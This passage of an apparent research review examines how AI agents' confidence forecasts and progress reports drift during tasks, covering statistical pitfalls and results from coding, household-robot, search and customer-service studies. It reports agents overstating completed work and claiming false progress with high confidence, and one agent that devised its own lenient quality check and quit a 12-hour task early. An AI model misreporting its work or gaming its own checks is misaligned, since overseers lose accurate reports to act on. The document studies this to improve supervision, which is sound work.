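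In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite: models' beliefs moved too much in response to new results, most of all in the first round. They had five frontier models choose chemical and biological experiments over ten rounds, and applied both the slope and the movement test to the models' beliefs about which ingredients belonged to the best candidate. The setting plausibly explains the difference, since He and colleagues' models reasoned without new outside evidence, while Akke and colleagues' models received fresh data each round. A coding agent that reads test results looks more like the second case. Neither study measured agents' forecasts of their own success, so we don't yet know which way those forecasts err on these tests.

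Akke and colleagues also corrected an error that matters when the tests are used on agents. A model asked the same question twice may answer 60% and then 65%. If each report is the underlying estimate plus an independent error with variance σ², every step adds 2σ² to movement even when the underlying estimate is rational. A typical error of 5 points adds 0.005 per step, or 0.20 over 40 steps, while a whole run starting at 50% should produce only 0.25 without such errors.

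They confirmed the problem on a simulated forecaster that updated perfectly but reported with noise. The uncorrected movement test found an excess of 0.024 per step, close to the theoretical value of 0.025. After correction the excess was −0.001, indistinguishable from zero. Their method relies on noise making each change tend to reverse the last, because two successive changes share one error with opposite signs. With agents, a simpler option is to ask the same question twice at the same checkpoint, in separate calls. The mean squared difference between the two answers is also 2σ², the amount to subtract for each step.

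Noise pushes the Martingale Score down too, so it can't explain He and colleagues' positive slopes. Subtracting noise is not always right, however. Augenblick and Rabin point out that large random swings in what someone actually believes are a departure from rationality. And if a harness acts on a single reading of the agent's confidence, noise in that reading can affect its decisions.

Rounding distorts the ratio less. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding forecasts to the nearest 5% left the ratio at 1.00, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.09.

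### How the time axis creates false drift

Runs differ in length, so researchers often line them up by normalised progress, the position in a run as a fraction of its final length. But final length can depend on the outcome.

Comparing runs at the same fraction of their final length can make a calibrated agent appear too pessimistic. Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed, with successes ending at step 2 and failures at step 10. The agent reports a 50% chance of success at step 1. From step 2 it knows the outcome and reports 100% or 0%, so it is calibrated at every step. At half of its final length, a successful run is at step 1 with a forecast of 50%, and a failed run is at step 5 with a forecast of 0%. The mean forecast is therefore 25%, which is 25 points below the actual success rate.

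| Method | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of final length | 50% (first step) | 25% (halfway) | 50% (last step) |
| Step number, unfinished runs only | 50% (step 1) | 0% (step 5) | 0% (step 10) |
| Step number, last forecast carried forward | 50% (step 1) | 50% (step 5) | 50% (step 10) |

The first row shows confidence falling and then recovering, but neither happened. The second row avoids fractions but loses the successful runs after step 2. Its forecasts of 0% are correct for the remaining runs, which all fail, but look 50 points too low against the overall success rate. In the third row, each finished run keeps its last forecast at all later steps. This restores the flat average, because a martingale that stops at a moment determined by past events is still a martingale.

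The value carried forward should be the agent's last forecast, even if it turned out to be wrong. If an agent's last forecast in a failed run was 90%, replacing it with 0% would erase the agent's error and create a downward drift that the agent never showed. The carried value should be used only in this calculation and not added to the log, and it is not new evidence.

Real agents' runs often differ in length. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and found that failed runs were longer than successful ones by an average of 22 steps for SWE-agent, 44 for OpenHands and 74 for Prometheus. The halfway point of a failed run therefore comes later on average, when the agent has had more time to run into problems.

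The gap can be wider still. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, studied a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. The model succeeded in 20.1% of its runs, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, which implies that failed runs lasted about four times as long as successful ones. Before any special training, its mean confidence was 48% both in the first three steps and over all steps. Compared with the success rates for the same steps, it was overconfident by 28 points early on and 42 points overall.

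Both figures are correct. The first applies to a run that has just begun, and the second to a randomly chosen moment of the agent's working time, most of which goes into runs that fail. The agent's confidence didn't fall as the successful runs finished and left mostly failures behind. A flat average among unfinished runs can therefore be a sign of growing overconfidence. The rule that a calibrated average stays flat applies only when every run remains in the calculation. It helps to plot the average over all runs and the average over unfinished runs, with the number of unfinished runs at each step.

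Kaddour and colleagues placed their checkpoints at fractions of each run's final length, so the time axis could have contributed to the fall in Opus's forecasts. In the invented example, the dip comes entirely from failed runs having far lower forecasts than successful ones at the same fraction. In the Opus runs, the two groups' forecasts stayed within 5 points, so this mechanism is unlikely to explain a 41-point fall. Asking the second copy for forecasts at fixed steps of the saved runs would settle whether the time axis contributed, without rerunning the coding agent.

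Normalised progress can also make early warning look easier than it is. Halfway through the invented runs, every success is at 50% and every failure is at 0%, which gives an AUROC of 1. A supervisor could not make that comparison while the runs are in progress, because all of them are at 50% at step 1 and the successes are over by step 2.

In their study of web-search agents, Li and colleagues used 11 evenly spaced fractions of each run and kept only runs of at least 11 steps, so that each fraction would fall on a different step. But this selects runs by length. On Humanity's Last Exam, one of their three benchmarks, runs averaged 13.5 steps, so the cut-off probably removed many of them. If short runs succeed more often there, as they do for coding agents, the remaining sample is harder than the full benchmark.

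### Four ways to compare successes with failures

Run length also distorts measures of discrimination. To calculate an AUROC for reports made during runs, researchers usually label every step with the eventual outcome of its run. Hathidara notes that a step from a successful run can then have higher confidence than one from a failed run for three unrelated reasons: its task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the two steps come at different depths (positions in their runs). He separates these reasons with four versions of the AUROC that differ only in which steps they compare.

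The *pooled* version compares any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one. The *between-task* version first replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so that only differences between tasks count. The *within-task* version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and averages the results over tasks that have both. The *depth-matched* version also requires the two steps to have the same number, such as step 4 of each attempt.

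Two hypothetical agents show why the distinction matters. The first agent's reports reflect only how hard the task is. It reports an 80% chance of success throughout every attempt at an easy task, where four of five attempts succeed, and 20% throughout every attempt at a hard one, where one of five succeeds. With one report per attempt, its pooled AUROC is 0.80 and it is perfectly calibrated. But its within-task AUROC is 0.5, because every attempt at a task gets the same number. Its reports would help someone decide which tasks to give the agent, but not which attempts to stop.

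The second agent starts at 95% confidence and drops 5 points at every step, whatever happens. One attempt at a task succeeds after 2 steps and another fails after 10. Eight of the failed attempt's steps come after step 2, so they have lower confidence than any step of the successful attempt, and the pooled and within-task AUROCs are both 0.90. The depth-matched AUROC is 0.5 because the two attempts always have the same confidence at the same step number.

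This agent is really just counting steps. Hathidara therefore adds a *depth-only baseline*, which ignores the agent and scores every step by its number, with earlier steps ranked higher. These are the results for the small ALFWorld model before training, over all steps of 128 tasks:

| Comparison | What it holds constant | Agent's confidence | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Nothing | 0.740 | 0.817 |
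| Between-task | Differences between attempts at a task | 0.884 | – |
| Within-task | Task | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Depth-matched, within-task | Task and step number | 0.633 | 0.5 by construction |

A simple step counter has a higher pooled AUROC than the agent's 0.740, which would look respectable on its own. The counter's advantage depends on mixing early and late steps. In the first three steps, its pooled AUROC is 0.499, while the agent's is 0.689. Most of the agent's early signal seems to come from differences between tasks, since its AUROC for those steps is 0.825 between tasks and only 0.606 within them.

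The depth-matched version comes closest to what a supervisor needs when choosing between attempts at the same task that have reached the same point. It discards some data, because it can use only steps at which a successful and a failed attempt both have reports. It also weights every such step equally, so a task where the attempts overlap for 30 steps counts 15 times as much as one where they overlap for two.

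The within-task comparisons need tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and these can be scarce. When Shen and colleagues ran one of their two coding agents eight times on each of 150 tasks, it solved 77 every time and never solved 28. Only the other 45 could contribute to a within-task AUROC. Only 20 of Hathidara's 128 tasks could contribute.

### Resampling tasks instead of reports

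All these figures need a confidence interval, and the number of reports is a poor guide to its width. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks, 8 runs of each and 40 reports per run, for a total of 32,000 reports. If the reports were independent, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But the 40 reports in a run share one outcome, so there are at most 800 independent results, and the standard error is at least 1.8 points. If each task either always succeeds or always fails, there are only 100 independent results, and the standard error is 5 points. Shen and colleagues' results are close to that extreme, since 105 of their 150 tasks had the same outcome in all eight runs.

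A *cluster bootstrap* takes this into account by resampling whole tasks:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every run and every report belonging to each drawn task.
3. Recalculate the bias at each checkpoint, the drift and the AUROC.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

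Calculating drift within each resample keeps each run's early and late reports paired. An agent that is generally optimistic about a task will be optimistic at both checkpoints, and subtracting the early bias from the late one removes this shared optimism. Calculating separate intervals for the two biases would lose this advantage.

Shen and colleagues had four models mark the first mistake in failed runs, and 81% of the marks fell either after the decisive drop in the chance of success or at a step with no drop. Treating the marks as independent gives an interval of 75% to 87%, which widens to 70% to 92% when resampling by task. Hathidara also warns that some of his own intervals, which he computed by resampling steps, understate the uncertainty.

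Sometimes the right unit to resample is larger than a task. Akke and colleagues had thousands of reasoning traces but only seven datasets, and they resampled the datasets first because they wanted their conclusions to hold for new datasets. If an agent is tested on several tasks from each of a few software projects, the project may be the safer unit, although a bootstrap with a handful of units is unreliable.

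On the 20 mixed tasks in ALFWorld, which the agent solved on some attempts and failed on others, Hathidara reports a within-task AUROC of 0.606 for the first three steps. The interval runs from 0.515 to 0.696, so it barely excludes chance (0.5). Adding more tasks, especially mixed ones, would narrow the interval, but doubling the number of reports per run would hardly narrow it.

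## Whether confidence starts too high: the measured profiles

Subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast works only if an agent is equally overconfident throughout its runs. Researchers who have tracked forecasts during runs generally find that overconfidence changes, but they disagree about how. Some found that agents are most overconfident at the start. Others found that overconfidence grows as the agent works, or that confidence falls during the run and rebounds when the work is finished.

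### Confidence that rises during the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave coding agents 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and up to 70 tool calls for each, a limit that seldom constrained them. After each call, the agent received a status message with the number of calls used and a request to estimate how likely it was to resolve the issue with those that remained. The agent gave a final estimate after submitting its changes.

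The instructions warned that a task might be "extremely difficult or impossible" and explained that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task. All the agents still overestimated their success rates.

The experiment covered five Claude and five OpenAI configurations, two of which were GPT-5.1 without reasoning and GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became much less overconfident. Most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents became familiar with a task, and reasoning models forecast no better than the others and sometimes worse. Barkan and colleagues had expected both familiarity and reasoning to improve forecasts.

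The rise in the Sonnet models' average is unlikely to be an artefact of runs ending at different times. When an agent submitted its work early, Barkan and colleagues used its last estimate for all later steps, so every task stayed in the average. If the estimates had been calibrated, their average would therefore have stayed flat.

The Sonnet models gained confidence faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. At first this separated the successes from the failures, and AUROC improved. Later, confidence on the eventual failures caught up, perhaps because forecasts on the successful tasks had little room left to rise, and AUROC dropped below its starting level. Several Sonnet models ranked their runs much better again when they reflected on the work they had submitted, so their late forecasts were a poor guide to how well they could judge finished work.

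Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results on single questions. In those studies, by Cash and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, many models were more overconfident after answering a question than before.

Overconfidence also grew in four experiments in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026). The agent doing the task reported its chance of success at every step. Two experiments used the same 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different articles, and allowed up to six steps. The other two used ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks, and allowed up to 50. Each gap in the table is the mean forecast at a step minus the success rate among runs that reached that step.

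| Model and task | Success rate, all runs | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

The two Qwen models started out underconfident, but all four agents were heavily overconfident late in their runs. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 reports, because it usually finished in two or three steps.

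These gaps would grow even if the forecasts stayed the same, because successful runs finish sooner and leave a lower success rate among the runs that remain. A rough calculation can separate this effect from a rise in the forecasts. Llama succeeded in 31.7% of its runs, so an early gap of 30.1 points means its early forecasts averaged at most about 62%. Its late forecasts averaged at least 83%, since the success rate among the remaining runs can't be below zero. Average forecasts in unfinished runs therefore rose by at least 21 points, although some of that rise could have come from runs with the highest forecasts lasting longest. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same calculation gives at most 40% early and at least 42% late. Its forecasts may barely have risen, and most of the 54-point change in its gap could be due to successful runs ending.

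The late gap matters to someone supervising a live run, whatever its cause. If Llama reports an 85% chance of success at step 45, the run will still almost certainly fail.

### Confidence that falls and then rebounds

Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of the model judge the work. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where repairs change 107 lines across four files on average, and the coding runs lasted up to about 15 minutes. They collected one estimate before each run, based on the task and the existing code, one at each of the three checkpoints during the run, and one from the finished patch. The table gives all five estimates, with each model's success rate beside its name.

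| Model and measure | Before the run | 25% | 50% | 75% | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2-Codex (35%)**: mean forecast | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| ECE | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro (22%)**: mean forecast | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| ECE | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
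| **Claude Opus 4.5 (27%)**: mean forecast | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |
| ECE | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

All three models became less confident as the run went on, then more confident when they saw the finished patch, by 10 points for Gemini, 26 for GPT and 44 for Opus. Only 27% of Opus's repairs worked, so its average confidence was 10 points too low at the last checkpoint and 34 points too high on the finished patch. An evaluator who asked Opus only before and after the run would have seen its average fall from 64% to 61% and missed the dip in between.

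Forecasts fell in successful runs as well as failed ones, so a drop was not a useful warning of failure. Estimates dropped in 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Opus runs, and the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other. Opus's forecasts fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), a weak but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The other two models showed no significant relationship between the drop and the outcome. Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern "cold feet".

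Each estimate came from a fresh copy with different evidence, so the rebound doesn't show one reviewer revising its estimate. During the run, one copy read a partial trajectory, including any dead ends, and was prompted to consider "signs of confusion". At the end, another copy saw the patch and the modified code, and had to estimate whether the patch was correct. A repair that took several false starts can still produce a tidy patch. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that reviewers trust plausible-looking patches too much. They note in support that all three models ranked the tasks slightly better before seeing any patch than after, although the differences were not significant.

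Individual runs did not always follow the average. For one repair to a login service, the estimate rose from 72% before the run to 78% during it and 92% for the finished patch, which failed. Across all the models and methods in the study, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%.

### Forecasts that start near certainty

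The clearest front-loaded profile comes from the household robots in EmbodiedMonitor, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues. They gave eight models the same 100 tasks, which ranged from single gestures to chores with several goals and allowed 2 to 15 rounds of decisions. Before acting, the agent listed the requirements it expected to meet by the end. It could revise this forecast in every round, and after the run it listed the requirements it believed it had met.

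Before starting, the models generally forecast that they would meet nearly all the requirements. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but after finishing they still generally claimed to have met more requirements than they had. All eight models showed this pattern, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Each list also came with a confidence score, which was the agent's probability that the list was exactly right, not that it would succeed at the task. An agent that is 90% sure it will meet only two of three requirements is confident that it will fail. The lists became more accurate between the start and the end, but the models also became more confident in them, so much of the overconfidence remained. The table shows the ECE of these scores as percentages.

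| Model | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.3 | 34.8 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14.4 | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34.5 | 27.1 | 19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.1 | 15.4 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.6 | 18.7 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.2 | 44.5 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.2 | 43.5 | 35.4 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 40.1 | 33.0 | 22.1 |

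Calibration improved at each stage for every model except Terra, which was best calibrated during the run.

Average forecasts fall smoothly, although forecasts in individual runs change abruptly. Agents changed their list in only 12.5% of consecutive pairs of reports. When they did, forecast accuracy rose by an average of 36 to 59 points, depending on the model. In 91% of the pairs with no change, the agent still predicted complete success. The average therefore seems to fall because a few runs at a time make large corrections while most still predict complete success. Subtracting the average error from every forecast would correct the unrevised forecasts too little and might lower the revised ones too far.

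Yang and colleagues also looked at what changed the confidence scores when the list stayed the same. Models generally became more confident after first seeing an object they needed, and less confident after an explicit error message. They also became more confident after reporting progress that had not happened, though less so than after real progress. When an agent revised its forecast while falsely reporting progress, predicted completion rose by 31 points on average and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.

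Part of the initial optimism may be specific to this benchmark. Yang and colleagues deliberately disrupted about half of the runs, for example by making the robot drop an object or stop before reaching its destination. An agent that didn't expect these disruptions would start out too confident even if it judged its own ability correctly.

Results from web-search agents are weaker evidence that overconfidence is greatest at the start of a run. In the study by Li and colleagues, mean confidence fell from 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the end, and ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.34. The agents succeeded 31% of the time, so they were still 34 points too confident when they finished. These averages don't show whether confidence was even higher at the start.

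Li and colleagues also don't specify which runs the averages cover. The overall success rates on the three benchmarks were 32.0%, 34.1% and 49.8%, so combining all the runs couldn't give a rate as low as 30.8%. They may have included only runs of at least 11 steps, as in their main analysis, or only some of the models.

The 12-point fall in mean confidence, from 77% at the halfway point to 65% at the end, is hard to reconcile with another result from the same paper. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run in successful runs, and 6 points lower in failed ones. If 31% of the runs succeeded, these changes would almost cancel out (0.31 × 15 − 0.69 × 6 ≈ +0.5 points). Either the two results describe different runs, or confidence at the halfway point was unusually high for the first 70%. The 77% and 65% figures are therefore unsuitable as a general correction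 for search agents.

### Why the profiles disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Who reported | What the number or list described | When | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Acting agent | Chance of fixing the issue with the calls left | After every tool call | Rising for Claude Sonnet, falling for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues | Acting agent | Chance that the run succeeds | Every step | Gap rising among unfinished runs |
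| Kaddour and colleagues | Second copy | Chance that the run or finished patch succeeds | Before, at 25%, 50% and 75%, and after | Falling, then rebounding |
| Yang and colleagues | Acting agent | Requirements met by the end | Before, every round, and after | Front-loaded |
| Li and colleagues | Acting agent | Chance that the next action finds useful information | Every tool call | High halfway, lower at the end |

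The sharpest disagreement is between the two coding studies, in which Claude Sonnet models became more confident while doing the work and copies of Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident while watching it. One plausible reason is that an acting agent gives each forecast in the same conversation as its own plans, explanations and earlier forecasts, while a fresh copy has no earlier forecast to stay consistent with. Khullar and colleagues' finding that models rate their work more favourably in the conversation where they produced it is consistent with this. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the household robots were also acting agents with their past forecasts in view, and they lowered their predictions.

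Lin and colleagues provide the best evidence that the drift in agents' confidence depends on what they are asked about. In the ALFWorld runs, agents became more underconfident about their current actions and more overconfident about the outcome. Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its actions by 22.5 points early on and by 31.1 points late, while its forecasts of the outcome went from too low to much too high. Llama's underestimate of its actions also grew, from 10.7 to 13.3 points. The fall in confidence among web-search agents, who were mainly asked about their next action, is therefore weak evidence that their outcome forecasts would fall.

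The change in what the reviewer could see probably explains the rebounds better than the tone of the question does. Kaddour and colleagues' instruction to look for bugs lowered average estimates for the same finished patches by 13 to 15 points. An effect of that size could explain Gemini's 10-point rebound, but not Opus's 44-point rebound.

Both coding studies used real software repairs, so the type of task alone can't explain why their profiles move in opposite directions. Difficulty might contribute, since the models solved only 22% to 35% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and a hard repair gives an observer more signs of trouble. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that starting confidence depends more on the model than on the task. The two Qwen models started underconfident on quite different tasks, while Gemini and Llama started overconfident.

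Task type is a more convincing explanation for the household robots, which receive a new picture after every action and can see that a door is still closed. An agent repairing software may get no warning that a hidden test will fail.

Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. On the same HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than the older Qwen2.5-32B but was overconfident at every step, including the early steps where Qwen was underconfident. Generation also doesn't determine the shape of the profile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 belong to the same generation, but the forecasts rose in one study and fell in the other. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the only model with a large fall in overconfidence was GPT-4o, one of the oldest tested.

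**The choice of checkpoints.** The same forecasts can show confidence starting too low or too high, depending on which checkpoints are used. At step 1, Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 16.6 points on HotpotQA. When Lin and colleagues grouped the same forecasts by normalised progress, the opening quarter of the run showed overconfidence. Two thirds of the runs had exactly three steps, so their first forecast came a third of the way through, after the opening quarter. Only longer runs had a forecast that early, and those runs failed more often. This is a real-data example of the distortion from run length described in the previous section.

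Missing reports can also create a false profile. Hathidara's software entered 50% whenever a report was missing or unreadable, and his small ALFWorld model showed a flat average of 48%. In a separate test on WebShop, the untrained model produced a readable confidence tag only 8% of the time. If many of its ALFWorld reports were also missing, the flat average reflects the software's default more than a steady, moderate forecast by the model.

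The coding studies seem most likely to disagree because they differ in who reports, what evidence the reporter sees and what it is asked, but nobody has varied these one at a time. A direct test would use a single set of saved runs. The acting agent and fresh copies of it would answer an identically worded question at the same fixed steps, and half of the copies would see only the current code, not the trajectory. If the acting agent's forecasts rose while the copies' fell, the difference would come from who was reporting. If only the copies that read the trajectory became less confident, the cause would be seeing the agent's false starts.

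Until someone runs such a test, it's safer to assume only that agents start out overconfident, not that their overconfidence is greatest at the start. Initial forecasts were too high for every model in the studies by Barkan, Kaddour and Yang and their colleagues, and for two of the four models Lin and colleagues tested. Even within one study, Opus and Gemini were most overconfident before the run, while GPT-5.2-Codex was most overconfident about the finished patch. A correction fitted to one model and question may therefore not work for another model or question.

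### Runs that last for hours

The profiles so far come from fairly short runs. Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents worked for about 15 minutes at most, and the other studies set limits ranging from 15 decisions to 80 tool calls. Extending any of these curves to a run that lasts hours would be a guess, because the agent would have more time to discover problems but also more time to forget them or to build on an early mistake.

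The newest evidence on longer work is mostly about how agents estimate time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for periods ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. In separate experiments, agents predicted how long a task would take or estimated afterwards how long it had taken. The main tests used GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1.

Agents mostly overestimated the time they would need, whereas people tend to underestimate it, an error known as the planning fallacy. Agents that overrate their chance of success may therefore still be pessimistic about time, and an evaluator can't infer one bias from the other. An agent might predict that a repair will take an hour and almost certainly work, then finish in ten minutes with a patch that fails.

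Agents also judge elapsed time poorly without a clock. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed time cues from the record of a finished run before asking how long it had taken. The typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable, mostly on short questions padded to fill the requested time. If an agent is asked about its chance of success in the time remaining but isn't told the current time, an apparent change in its confidence may only reflect a poor guess of the time.

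An optimistic agent can also end a long run before reaching most of its checkpoints. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a research task that gave the agent 12 hours to reconstruct a scene. Qwen3.5-27B devised its own measure of quality, scored well on it and stopped after 12.1 minutes, judging its results excellent and ready to submit. The measure compared the reconstruction with a single reference view, so a method could score well while missing surfaces visible only from other angles.

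An evaluator collecting hourly reports would get none from this run, and would have no last forecast to carry forward unless the harness prompted the agent for one when it stopped. If the most confident agents regularly stop this early, leaving them out will understate overconfidence in long runs.

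## How reports of work completed go wrong during a task

Agents make many errors in reports of completed work, even though these reports should be easier to get right than outcome forecasts, which depend on what happens later. Some errors overstate progress and others understate it. Household robots increasingly count unfinished work as done, while customer-service agents often name a stage they have already passed.

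### Household robots that overstate what they have done

EmbodiedMonitor, the benchmark of simulated homes, checks reports of completed work in every round of a run. Yang and colleagues gave each model 100 tasks. Fifteen required only a bodily action, 25 required finding and approaching something, 25 involved handling a single object, and 35 combined several goals. In each round, the agent received one first-person picture, a text list of the visible objects and the history of the run. It listed the requirements it had met and stated whether its last action had made progress, changed nothing or undone progress. A program then compared both answers with the simulator's record.

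The simulator's deliberate disruptions could also leave a door unresponsive or turn the lights back on after the robot had switched them off. Whenever an action was eligible for one of the 17 disruptions, the simulator applied one with 80% probability, up to two or three times per run. The agent received no error message and had to notice the problem in the next picture or object list.

All eight models overstated their completed work more later in a run than earlier. Their later reports exceeded true completion by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Seven of the models also became less confident in these reports, but their accuracy fell further than their confidence did. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 96% to 97% confidence throughout.

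For every model, these reports were still better calibrated than the outcome forecasts from the same rounds. The ECE ranged from 4.6% to 22.8% for completed work and from 9.2% to 44.5% for the forecasts. Confidence also helped to distinguish correct from incorrect lists within runs that contained both, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.95 for seven models and 0.56 for Gemini.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the state of a task becomes harder to verify as the work goes on. At first almost nothing is done, so an agent can be right by reporting that it has met no requirements. Later, it has to separate the requirements it has met from those it hasn't, and check that the ones it met earlier are still met.

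Some arithmetic supports the idea that agents become worse at this during a run. The bias in a progress report is

bias = (share unmet × rate of counting unmet items as met) − (share met × rate of overlooking met items)

In these runs the overstatement grew as the work advanced, although a constant error rate would have made it shrink. An agent that wrongly counts 20% of unmet requirements as met, and never overlooks one it has met, overstates progress by 20 points when nothing is done but by only 10 points when half is done, because fewer requirements are left to miscount. If half of the requirements are unmet late in a run, an overstatement of 10.6 to 22.0 points means the agent wrongly counts at least 21% to 44% of them. One likely reason is that by then the agent has tried to meet some of these requirements and assumes its actions worked.

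The disruptions probably created more of these failed attempts than an ordinary home would. The comparison between early and late reports is also imperfect. Yang and colleagues split each run's reports into thirds, but some short runs had too few to fill all three, so the thirds don't cover exactly the same tasks.

### False progress and missed setbacks

The agents' statements about their last action show where some of the false credit comes from. Yang and colleagues examined the steps where an agent reported progress although nothing relevant had changed, and defined four kinds of error.

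| Error | Task | What happened | Confidence in "progress" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Wash your face, then eat bread | The agent ate an aubergine and inferred that it had eaten the bread | 96% |
| Conditions not met | Close the door, then sit down | It sat down with the door still open | 99% |
| Searching counted as progress | Eat bread, then read | It looked for bread and found none | 58% |
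| Credit given twice | Find a seat or bed and climb onto it | It moved within range of the seat, but it had been in range already | 96% |

The mix of the four kinds of false progress report varied between models. Wrong objects accounted for 71% of the false reports from GPT-6 Luna and 67% of those from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while 54% of GPT-6.1 Terra's involved unmet conditions. A check that the agent is handling the right object would therefore help Luna more than Terra. These shares depend on how GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the eight models tested, sorted the reports. The simulator had already established that the reports were false.

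Agents also missed setbacks. In one run, a disruption made the robot drop its bread. The agent saw an empty hand and reported with 88% confidence that it had made progress by eating, although the bread was visible on the floor and the robot's hunger level had not changed. In another run, DeepSeek correctly reported progress after picking up a mop, then reported no change when the mop fell, with 99% confidence both times.

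The mop example also shows a limit of reporting progress as a percentage. Holding a mop is only a preparatory step, so dropping it doesn't change the share of requirements met. The percentage can be correct even though the agent now has more work to do. Only the separate question about the last action could have revealed the setback, and the agent answered it wrongly.

All eight models were less likely to be correct when they reported progress than when they reported no change, but their confidence was not correspondingly lower. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro were even underconfident when they reported no change. A supervisor who can check only a few reports should start with those that claim progress.

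A false report can also distort the agent's forecast of the final result. If the agent believes that it has eaten the bread, it sees one fewer obstacle to success. As the previous section described, when agents revised their forecasts while falsely reporting progress, the forecasts became more optimistic and less accurate. Yang and colleagues conclude that errors about single steps spread to the forecast. This is plausible, but the agent gives the report and the forecast in the same round, so a single misreading of the picture could have caused both errors. A direct test would correct the false report in a copy of the history and ask for the forecast again. A lower forecast would show that the false report had raised the original one.

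Agents also report false progress outside simulated homes. Wang and colleagues cite a pilot study by Park and Choi of a single long-running agent that worked in repeated cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but most cycles showed no measured gain.

### Customer-service agents that lag behind their work

The customer-service tasks in τ²-bench produced a different pattern. Wang and colleagues required the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four labels. These meant that the agent was still gathering information, that it was about to act, that something had changed but the task was not finished, or that nothing was left to do.

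Four of the 11 models that ran the full set of telecom tasks labeled about 10% of their messages or fewer. The table shows how often the other seven models chose the correct label. It also includes Claude Opus 5, which ran most of the set. The figures for gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-astra come from replies with the JSON wrapper removed.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
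| gpt-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| gpt-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 79.5% | about 16% | 84.1% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| grok-4.6 | 96.4% | about 54% | 92.9% |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| claude-opus-5 | – | 94.7% | 63.6% |
| gpt-6-astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

In the middle stage of the task, gpt-4.1's reports were right in only 5.8% of cases and gpt-5.5's in only 11.5%. Testing only at the start and the end would have made both models' reports look reliable. Accuracy also fell during the middle stage, although the correct label stayed the same. For claude-sonnet-5, it dropped from 30.5% in the first fifth of that stage to 5.1% in the last fifth.

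Most of these errors understated progress. Among the five models that were weakest mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels placed the agent at a stage before the first change, and only 10% to 18% marked the task as complete. A harness that relies on an exaggerated report may stop too early, while one that relies on an outdated report may repeat work or keep a finished run going.

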